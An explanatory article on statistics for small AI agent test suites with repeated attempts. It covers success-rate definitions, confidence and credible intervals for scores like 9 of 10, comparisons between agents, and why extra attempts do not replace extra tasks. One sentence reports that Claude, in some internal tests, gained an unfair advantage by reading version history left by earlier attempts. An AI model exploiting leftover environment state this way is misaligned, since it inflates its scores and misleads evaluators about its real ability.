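# Statistical reporting for small agentic test suites with repeated attempts

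## What a success rate on a few agent tasks is meant to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, calling other software and responding to the results. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on a suite, which is a fixed set of tasks, and report the share the agent completed. Many suites have a few dozen tasks, and some have fewer than ten. Evaluators often let the agent try each task more than once.

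Suppose an evaluator reports that an agent solved 9 of 10 tasks but doesn't state how many attempts it was allowed per task. Most readers will call this "a 90% success rate", which could refer to several different quantities. For a real agent, these quantities can differ greatly.

### Tasks, attempts and the harness

A task is one problem in the suite, with its own starting state and check for success. The check normally looks at the state of the environment after the attempt. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

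An attempt (Anthropic uses the word "trial") is one complete run of the agent on a task from a fresh start. The protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, restarts both the environment and the agent's history for each attempt and passes on no solution or feedback from earlier ones. Evaluators may replace an attempt that a machine fault ruined, but attempts that failed because the agent made a mistake, refused or exhausted a limit still count as failures. Otherwise, an evaluator could rerun inconvenient failures and blame them on the infrastructure.

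The harness is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retry rules, and limits on time or on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A success rate measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published computations, and then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the task descriptions and moved to a less restrictive harness. A limit alone can also change the result. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once the institute lifted the cap.

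The attempt budget, k, is the number of attempts allowed before a task counts as failed. It differs from the time or token limit within one attempt, which many papers also call a budget, and from N, the number of attempts the evaluator recorded per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a benchmark of 89 tasks in which each agent attempts every task five times and receives a fractional success rate for each. N is therefore 5, but k is 1 because the score describes single attempts. *ThunderSync* records three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, so N and k are both 3. In the invented result, the number of tasks, M, is 10, and a reader knows neither N nor k.

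### Why the suites are small

With more tasks, many of the difficulties below would shrink. Evaluators have practical reasons for stopping early.

Long tasks take a lot of work to build. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) list what each hand-designed task needed: a plausible project, a solution that runs reproducibly, reliable hidden tests, and a grader that gives partial credit. They had 46 such tasks and reached a total of 77 largely by automating the construction of new ones.

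They are also expensive to run. An attempt in that suite can last three hours, and Li and colleagues estimate that one pass over the 77 tasks costs from about $285 with the cheapest of 15 models to about $30,581 with GPT-6-astra, the strongest. Five attempts per task with that model would cost around $150,000. Older suites with shorter tasks are far cheaper. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, put a full run with GPT 5.2 Codex at $225. That is less than half a dollar per task, compared with $397 per task for GPT-6-astra on the longer suite. Other software suites can also be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites more than $2,200 for a single pass of one model over SWE-bench Multimodal. Each of these sums pays for measuring one configuration, and a new prompt or tool has to be measured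 again.

Checking the results can also take a lot of labour. The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks. AISI has only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. It warns that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimates.

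A small suite is often sensible. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. This argument weakens as the agent matures and the differences of interest get smaller.

### The attempts behind the figure

A task can count as "solved" if a single attempt succeeds, if at least one of k attempts does, or if all k do. The probabilities of these outcomes, averaged over tasks, are usually called pass@1, pass@k, and pass^k, respectively. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, then with four independent attempts per task it would solve about 94% of tasks at least once and about 6% of them every time.

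Gaps this large occur in real records. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each. In one of its settings, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, so its success rate is either 76% or 0%. An Opus model passed 17 tasks at least once and six on all eight attempts, for a rate of either 68% or 24%. Which model ranks higher depends on whether a task counts as passed after one success or only after eight.

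The right definition depends on the use. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. One success is enough only if somebody can recognise it. A programmer with a good test suite can run four candidate fixes and keep the one that works, but a bank customer whose transfer went wrong three times before it went right can't simply discard the failed attempts.

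The invented result of 9 out of 10 estimates pass@1 directly if each task was attempted once. If a task counted as solved when any of five attempts succeeded, the single-attempt rate could be much lower. If a task counted as solved only when every attempt succeeded, the single-attempt rate is probably above 90%.

The denominator of a success rate can count repeated attempts at a single task. AISI reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. This rate estimates p_i, the probability of success on that task i, and gives little information about other tasks. On AISI's other simulated network, the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

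### The tasks behind the figure

Even if the evaluator settles on one attempt per task, a 90% success rate could describe either these ten tasks or tasks of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) gives the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is the expected success rate on the tasks in the suite, which is the average of p_1 to p_M. Generalized accuracy is the expected success rate on the wider population of tasks the suite represents.

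Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can differ even when an evaluator knows every task's success probability p_i exactly. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) imagine a population in which three quarters of the tasks are hard for the agent (success probability 0.2) and one quarter are easy (0.8). Generalized accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A suite with one task of each kind would have a benchmark accuracy of 0.5, and more attempts at those two tasks would not bring it closer to 0.35.

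Some users want benchmark accuracy, the agent's success rate on the specific tasks in the suite. For example, a team may rerun the same tasks after each change to check that the agent can still do them. Buyers and regulators almost never want this, because the agent will be deployed on other tasks. Yet the usual report gives a single percentage and leaves readers to assume that it applies both to the tested tasks and to those the agent will face in use.

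The distinction matters most for the interval around the percentage, which can be a confidence interval or a credible interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. A 95% credible interval does contain the true value with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the test. A different prior will give a different interval, and with only ten results the difference can be noticeable.

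Either kind of interval has to be wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. When the target is benchmark accuracy, chance enters only through the attempts, because the agent might have failed a task that it happened to solve. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough attempts make this uncertainty as small as one likes. When the target is generalized accuracy, chance also enters through the choice of tasks. Another ten tasks from the same population might have been harder, and running the first ten a thousand times each gives no information about that. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the document, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues can narrow the wider interval with mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question but require more assumptions.

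### The binomial model, and how agent tests break it

Most simple calculations on a result like 9 of 10 rest on the binomial model. It assumes that each of n results is a success with the same probability p, and that the results are independent, so that once p is known, one result is no help in predicting another. The number of successes X then follows

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

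where C(n, x) counts the ways to choose which x of the n results are the successes. If p is 0.9, the chance of exactly 9 successes in 10 is about 39%. If p is 0.7 it is still about 12%. So an agent well below 90% can produce this result without any unusual luck. That much holds if the model holds, and agent tests strain it in several ways.

Tasks in the same suite rarely have the same probability of success. In the four-task suite used in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the share of runs that finished at all ranged from 62% on one task to 95% on another. In Li and colleagues' suite of 77 tasks, 13 of 15 models solved the most widely solved task, but 24 tasks went unsolved. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adds that agents fail different tasks in the same benchmark for different reasons, which an overall solve rate cannot show.

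How much damage this does depends on the target. With one attempt at each of M fixed tasks, the variance of the number solved is

M · p̄ · (1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the p_i. The first term is the binomial variance, and unequal difficulty only subtracts from it. In the extreme case the agent always solves nine of the ten tasks and never the tenth. It will then score 9 of 10 every time, with no variation at all, though the binomial model predicts swings of about one task either way. For benchmark accuracy, binomial intervals are therefore too wide. For generalized accuracy they are fine, provided that the tasks are random draws from the population and each gets a single attempt, because every result then has the same chance of success before anyone knows which task will come up. NIST reports the same pattern for the ordinary standard error of an average: too cautious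 for benchmark accuracy, valid for generalized accuracy. The trouble starts when an evaluator makes five attempts at each of ten tasks and treats them as fifty independent results.

Attempts are not independent when they share something besides the agent, such as an environment. Anthropic gives one example that lowers scores and one that raises them. If a machine has too little memory, several attempts fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. Faults in the harness can also affect whole groups of tasks. Li and colleagues had to fix three defects that prevented any task with a separate checking environment from producing a score.

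An unreported retry rule changes the meaning of p from the chance that one attempt succeeds to the chance that a series of attempts does. If the agent sees feedback between attempts, later attempts also depend on earlier ones. If the harness stops at the first success, hard tasks get more attempts than easy ones and so count for more in the pooled share of successful attempts.

Generalized accuracy assumes that the suite resembles a random draw from some population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu state this assumption and warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model. Hong and colleagues, for example, removed a chart-making task from Epoch's hand-chosen suite because one model could already do it acceptably most of the time. That is reasonable for a test meant to track what models cannot yet do, but it pushes scores below the success rate on Epoch's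 work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard in a later round, and the same caution applies to that result.

Asgari and colleagues measured how far selection can move a result by choosing a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different rules. When they sampled at random, 27.4% of the chosen tasks ended in failure, compared with 53.0% when a language model picked the tasks it judged difficult. Deliberate selection can also work well. By taking tasks in turn from different categories, such as the software project they came from, they estimated one agent's success rate on all 500 tasks to within 0.8 percentage points. A reader who knows the selection rule can allow for its effect, but the evaluator in the invented example gave only the count.

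## Exact and Bayesian intervals for a handful of results

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example allowed one attempt per task and drew the ten tasks at random from the population of interest. The binomial model then applies to generalized accuracy, where p is the chance that the agent solves a new task from that population. Even in this case, the easiest one, the interval given in most textbooks is badly inaccurate.

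### The textbook interval

The observed success rate is p̂ = X/n, here 9/10. Under the binomial model its standard error, roughly the typical distance between p̂ and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, so p̂ should land within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the usual recipe puts p̂ in its place:

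p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. For 9 successes out of 10, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10) = 0.095, and the interval runs from 71% to 109%. For 10 out of 10, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a formula for when an interval's limits fall outside the possible range. With ten results, this happens at scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The paper also reports both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use test, in which agents had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

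An evaluator could cut the interval off at 100%, but its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value, would still be too low. If the true rate is 90%, the agent will solve all ten tasks in 35% of studies, and the resulting zero-width interval at 100% will miss the true rate. Very low scores add a few more misses, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate in only 65% of studies.

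The Wald interval's problem fades in large samples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 300 positives in 2,000 texts, the Wald interval runs from 13.4% to 16.6%, almost the same as better methods give. But the improvement is slow and uneven, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed by exact calculation in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. With 100 results, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. With a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% for 17 results and 91.9% for 40. Coverage jumps because the number of successes is always a whole number, so a tiny change in the true rate p or the number of results n can make the interval for one possible score miss the true rate. A common textbook rule allows the Wald interval when n·p and n·(1 − p) are both at least 5.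 The case with 40 results meets this rule, since both values are 20, even though its coverage is only 91.9%.

### Building better intervals

Clopper and Pearson proposed an interval in 1934 that does without the normal approximation. It contains every value of p that the observed result does not make too surprising. To find the lower limit for 9 of 10, one looks for the p at which 9 or more successes would have a probability of just 2.5%:

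10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.555.

The upper limit is the p at which 9 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.997.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is 55.5% to 99.7%. An agent that fails nearly half the time could have produced this result, but it would be unlikely to.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation and drops the step of putting p̂ into the standard error. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that same p. Squaring both sides of (p̂ − p) = ±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a quadratic equation. With z = 1.96, it is

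(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0.

For 9 of 10, the two solutions are 59.6% and 98.2%. The correction matters most at the lower end. If p were 59.6%, the standard error would be 15.5 percentage points instead of the Wald formula's 9.5, so an observed 90% would be 1.96 standard errors above p, the most that a 95% interval allows. The middle of the Wilson interval is 78.9%, the success rate the evaluator would get by adding about four results to the data, half of them successes.

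Agresti and Coull turned this observation into a rule for teaching, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues recommend a version of it for 40 or more results because it is easy to remember. For 9 successes out of 10, Agresti and Coull's rule gives an interval of 57.1% to 100.1%, which still slightly exceeds 100%.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, here the uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data, which is proportional to p⁹(1 − p), gives the posterior, the distribution of p after seeing the results. Beta priors make this calculation easy because a Beta(a, b) prior combined with s successes and f failures gives a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so nine successes and one failure give a Beta(10, 2) posterior.

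Leaving out 2.5% of the posterior at each end gives a 95% credible interval from 58.7% to 97.7%. The posterior mean is 83%. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives probabilities for the true rate. There is a 68% probability that the rate exceeds 80%, but only a 30% probability that it exceeds 90%, the figure most readers would take from the headline.

Another standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With it, the interval for 9 of 10 is 61.9% to 98.9%.

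The table gives all five 95% intervals. The last column shows each method's coverage for an agent with a true rate of 90% on ten tasks.

| Method | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Coverage if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% | 65.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% | 98.7% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% | 93.0% |
| Uniform prior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% | 93.0% |
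| Jeffreys prior | 61.9% to 98.9% | 78.3% to 100% | 98.7% |

Under every method here except Wald, nine successes in ten single attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. If the evaluator allowed retries, these intervals describe the success rate under the retry rule, not the single-attempt rate.

### When the agent solves everything or nothing

A perfect score gives no reason to rule out any rate close to 100%, so the only useful limit is the lower one. An evaluator can then put the whole 5% allowance for error at that end. An agent with success rate p solves n tasks in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound

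p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 10 of 10, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 74.1%. This is higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 69.2% in the table because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error at the lower end, while the one-sided bound allows 5%.

The "rule of three" approximates the same bound as 1 − 3/n when n is large. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is about 1 − 3/n for large n. With ten tasks the rule gives 70%, slightly below the exact bound. With 30 it gives 90%, against an exact value of 90.5%. The bound rises slowly as tasks are added, even when the agent passes all of them. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes without a failure, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

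For 0 of 10, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 25.9%, or 30% by the rule of three. This case matters when success is the bad outcome, as in a test for a dangerous capability. An agent that fails all ten tasks could still succeed at one in four tasks of that kind.

With a uniform prior, 10 successes out of 10 give a Beta(11, 1) posterior. Its mean is 91.7%, and its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/11), or 76.2%.

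When an agent solves ten out of ten, the Jeffreys interval has a lower limit of 78.3%, which is too high for a method meant to have 95% coverage. An agent with a true rate of 75% gets this result in 5.6% of studies, and the interval excludes the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues replace the lower limit with 0.025^(1/n), which gives 69.2% for n = 10, the same as Clopper-Pearson. Their modified version also raises the upper limit for 9 of 10 to 100%.

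### Simulations

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), 80,000 in all, and they repeated the exercise five times. They built intervals on every data set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

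The Wald interval's coverage was below the nominal level at every sample size. Even with 100 results, the 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage is far lower for smaller samples, largely because the interval has zero width when the results are all successes or all failures. If all true rates are equally likely, all scores from 0 to n are too, so this happens in half of the data sets with three results and two in eleven of those with ten. In an exact calculation for this design, the 95% Wald interval covers the true rate about 50% of the time with three results and 77% with ten.

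The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider and contained the true value more often than intended.

The bootstrap failed along with Wald, although it is known for needing few assumptions. It creates new data sets by drawing from the observed results with replacement, computes the success rate in each, and takes the middle 95% of those rates. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws per data set, but more wouldn't help, because every redraw contains only observed results. With 9 successes and 1 failure, the bootstrap interval is 70% to 100%. With 10 successes, every redraw contains only successes, so the interval is 100% to 100%, the same as Wald's.

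The design favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true rates were mostly high or mostly low while the analysis kept its uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT methods, especially in small samples. This result is weaker than the main one, but the conditions are closer to what evaluators face.

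Newer simulations put more weight on extreme rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. With 15 results, the 95% Wald and bootstrap intervals each averaged about 69% coverage, while Wilson and Jeffreys averaged 96% and Clopper-Pearson 99%. Coverage in the worst single scenario was 17% for Wald and 91% for Wilson. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap did better, but its coverage with 15 results was still only 86%.

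The recommendations largely agree on the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues advise Wilson or a Bayesian interval, and Brown and colleagues advise Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 results. Arawjo advises Wilson for pass-or-fail data and warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 results. The evaluation framework *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses Wilson for accuracy and offers the bootstrap for other measures.

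Arawjo's software package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would give no interval for the invented suite. A cutoff makes sense for a program that chooses methods automatically for many kinds of data. But for a simple count of successes, the calculations above are still valid with ten results, and "60% to 98%" is more useful to a reader than 90% alone.

### Guaranteed coverage or a narrower interval

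The Clopper-Pearson interval is often called "exact" because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate, but its coverage can be well above 95%. With ten tasks there are only eleven possible scores, so coverage changes in jumps. If the true rate is 90%, the Wilson interval contains it when the agent scores 8, 9 or 10, which happens in 93.0% of studies. The Clopper-Pearson interval also contains it at a score of 7, so its coverage is 98.7%. Any ordinary method will either fall a little short of 95% here or go well over it.

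Brown and colleagues prefer intervals whose coverage is close to 95% on average, and they call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". Several statisticians objected in the discussion printed with their paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a much smaller fault than too little, and that the right exact method gives intervals that are only modestly wider. They pointed to the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which is narrower than Clopper-Pearson but still guarantees at least 95% coverage. With 25 results, its average width exceeded that of the Jeffreys interval by at most 2.5 percentage points.

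Brown and colleagues replied that this could still make the intervals 8% to 10% longer, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models only approximate reality, so actual coverage is approximate whatever the method's theoretical guarantee.

Agresti and Coull (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion: Comment*, took a middle position. They regard a "mid-P" version of the exact interval as nearly a gold standard, but in practice they prefer the Wilson interval. The mid-P method counts only half the probability of the observed score when measuring how surprising the result is. For 9 of 10, it gives an interval of 59.7% to 99.5%.

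For the invented result, the Clopper-Pearson interval spans 44.2 percentage points and the Wilson interval 38.6, so the guarantee adds 5.6 points of width. The extra width may be justified when somebody must certify that a success rate exceeds some minimum and a false assurance would be serious. Wilson is the better default for routine reporting. The reply about approximate models is especially relevant to agent tests, because the guarantee holds only under the binomial model. If several tasks share a codebase or a trick, for instance, every interval in the table is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

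### How much the prior matters

With ten results, a strong prior can outweigh the data. Suppose a sceptic expects a new agent to succeed about 20% of the time, as confidently as if they had already seen two successes in ten results. Their prior is Beta(2, 8). An optimist who expects 80% with the same confidence has a Beta(8, 2) prior. Both now see the agent solve 9 of 10 tasks.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that p > 80% |
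|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | Beta(11, 9) | 55% | 33.5% to 75.6% | under 1% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(10, 2) | 83% | 58.7% to 97.7% | 68% |
| Optimistic, Beta(8, 2) | Beta(17, 3) | 85% | 66.9% to 96.6% | 76% |

The sceptic's and the optimist's posterior means differ by 30 percentage points, and the sceptic's interval excludes the observed 90%. If the agent had solved 90 of 100 tasks, the same priors would give means of 84% and 89%.

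The uniform prior adds the equivalent of only two results and the Jeffreys prior only one, so they move the answer far less. For 9 of 10, the lower limit is 58.7% with the uniform prior and 61.9% with the Jeffreys prior. Malay Ghosh, another discussant of the 2001 paper, doubted that the choice between such priors matters much for this problem. In his view, any symmetric Beta(a, a) prior helps in the same way, by pulling the estimate towards one half.

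Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior throughout so that the benchmark results, rather than expectations about the model, determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give a narrower interval, but that interval is trustworthy only if the prior information is reliable, and evaluators seldom have reliable prior information. If a developer uses an optimistic prior, the credible interval partly reflects that optimism. Even a uniform prior is a choice, because it gives the same probability to a success rate above 90% as to one below 10%, which few people would believe about a strong agent on easy tasks.

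Prior information can also come from data. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six reference models from OpenAI ten times on each of 50 questions. They then used these results to work out where a new model ranked among the six. A correct answer to a question that only the best reference models could answer counted as stronger evidence than a correct answer to an easy one. With 20 questions, the most probable rank for each new model still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the probability of the most likely rank fell below 50%. So a good deal of outside data did not make ten questions enough to settle a ranking. (Hierarchical Bayesian models go further and estimate the prior itself from many tasks and agents.)

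An evaluator who uses an informative prior can also report the uniform-prior interval, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the ten results. Readers can also substitute their own prior if the report gives the raw count.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose the first agent, A, solves 9 of 10 tasks and a second agent, B, solves 5 of 10. A leads by 40 percentage points, but the strength of the evidence that A is better depends partly on whether both agents worked on the same tasks.

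If each agent had its own ten tasks, or if the evaluator published only the totals, the standard frequentist method is Fisher's exact test. The two agents have 14 successes in 20 results between them. If they were equally good, every way of distributing those 14 successes over the 20 results would be equally likely. Agent A would then end up with 9 or 10 of them with probability

(10 × 252 + 1 × 210) / 38,760 = 7.0%.

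Counting equally extreme results in B's favour doubles this to a two-sided p-value of 14%, well above the usual 5% threshold. If one agent scores 9 out of 10, the other must score 3 or lower for the difference to be significant, because a score of 4 gives a p-value of 5.7%.

The Bayesian calculation looks much more favourable to A. With separate uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(10, 2) for A and Beta(6, 6) for B, and the probability that A has the higher true rate is 96.8%. One can estimate this probability by drawing many pairs of values, one from each posterior, and calculating the fraction of pairs in which A's value is larger.

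These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The 14% covers differences in both directions, while the 96.8% concerns only whether A is better, so Fisher's one-sided 7.0% should be compared with the 3.2% posterior probability that B is better. The rest of the gap comes from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham, who showed that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, in which one agent is expected to succeed almost always and the other to fail almost always. The 7.0% is the posterior probability that B is better under a prior few evaluators would choose deliberately, in which A, the agent that came out ahead, is the one expected to fail.

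In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Fisher's test was too conservative in small samples, and the Wald interval for the difference fell far short of its intended coverage. Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, a common small-sample correction, raised coverage but made the intervals for the difference too wide to be useful, at more than 100 percentage points in the smallest samples.

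When both agents attempt the same ten tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. If the agents are equally good, a task that only one of them solved is equally likely to favour either. McNemar's test applies the binomial model with p = ½ to these tasks. The totals of 9 and 5 can arise in two ways:

- **B solved only tasks that A also solved.** Four tasks then favour A and none favours B. The exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%, and the mid-P version, which again counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 6.3%.
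- **B solved the one task that A failed.** Five tasks then favour A and one favours B. The exact p-value is 21.9%, and the mid-P version gives 12.5%.

The same headline scores can therefore reflect different amounts of evidence, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies. A Bayesian analysis of the same tasks, with a uniform prior on the chance that such a task favours A, gives a 96.9% probability that A is better in the first case and 93.8% in the second. Whether either figure justifies replacing B with A depends on how harmful a wrong choice would be.

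Specialists disagree about the best interval for a paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each task produces two correlated hidden scores, one per agent, and an agent succeeds when its score is above zero. In their simulations, it was the only paired method that kept the intended coverage in small samples. Arawjo compared this model with an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one task in each agent's favour before applying a Wald-type formula. Bonett-Price had better coverage in the worst scenario (92% vs 89%) and detected a difference between equally good agents less often (1.2% vs 2.3%). The Bayesian method detected real differences somewhat more often (24% vs 20%). Arawjo recommends Bonett-Price together with the mid-P version of McNemar's test.

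These differences between methods are small compared with the uncertainty from having only ten tasks. In the first case, where B solved no task that A failed, the Bonett-Price interval for A's lead runs from −2 to 69 percentage points.

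## Why more attempts do not replace more tasks

An evaluator with only ten tasks can collect more data by running each task again. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts at each task and succeeds in 90 of the 100. The Wilson formula then gives an interval of 83% to 94%, much narrower than the 60% to 98% for 9 successes in 10. But the formula assumes a hundred independent results, and ten attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about tasks in general. If the agent can't read a certain file format, it will probably fail all ten attempts at the one task that needs it.

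### Two sources of noise

Chance affects a success rate through both the choice of tasks and the agent's luck on each run. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this split to language models. Miller writes the score on each question as a conditional mean (the model's average score on that question over many runs) plus a random component that changes from run to run. For pass-or-fail tasks, the conditional mean is p_i.

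Two test suites can have the same average score but differ in how much results vary between attempts at the same task and from one task to another. NIST found that a set of language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent across attempts at each table question than at each fallacy question, but their performance differed more from one table question to the next.

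Milletarì and Kundu derive how each source contributes to the variance of the mean success rate. The argument treats the M tasks as independent draws from a population:

1. Hold the tasks fixed. The number of successes in N attempts at task i is binomial, so the observed rate for that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/N.
2. Average over the M tasks. If w is the population average of p_i(1 − p_i), called the within-task variance, the luck of the runs contributes w/(MN) on average.
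3. Now let the tasks vary. Even with unlimited attempts, the suite's score would be the average of p_1 to p_M. If τ² is the variance of p_i across the population, called the between-task variance, this average has variance τ²/M.
4. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

Variance of the mean success rate = τ²/M + w/(MN).

The variance of a suite's mean score has two parts, one from which tasks were sampled and one from differences between attempts at the same task. Running more attempts per task reduces only the second part, because it doesn't change which tasks were sampled. Adding tasks reduces both. If the goal is to estimate accuracy only on the benchmark's own tasks, those tasks are fixed, so the first part drops out.

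### What repeated attempts are worth

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + w).

It is 0 if every task has the same success probability and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the others. The sum τ² + w equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the generalized accuracy, so the variance above can also be written as

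μ(1 − μ)/(MN) · [1 + (N − 1) · ICC].

The first factor is the variance of MN independent results. The bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, measures how much the repetition inflates it. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

MN / [1 + (N − 1) · ICC].

With 10 tasks, 10 attempts at each and an ICC of 0.6, the effective sample size is 100/6.4, or about 16 independent results. As the number of attempts per task (N) grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by the ICC (M/ICC), which is about 17 here. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for an agent with a true success rate of 90%.

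| Attempts per task (10 tasks, ICC 0.6) | Effective sample size | Correct standard error | Standard error if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 16.7 | 7.3 | 0 |

Using 15.6 as the sample size in the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval of 67% to 98%. Running ten times as many attempts therefore raises the lower limit from 60% to 67%. Running twenty tasks once each would give a standard error of 6.7 points, which is lower than ten tasks can reach with any number of attempts. It would also take only a fifth as many attempts as running ten tasks ten times each.

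### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can calculate the standard error correctly without knowing the ICC. The usual method is to treat each task as one cluster. The evaluator calculates the agent's success rate on each task, takes the standard deviation s of these M rates, and divides it by √M. The rates vary both because the tasks differ and because of chance, so s/√M includes both terms of the variance.

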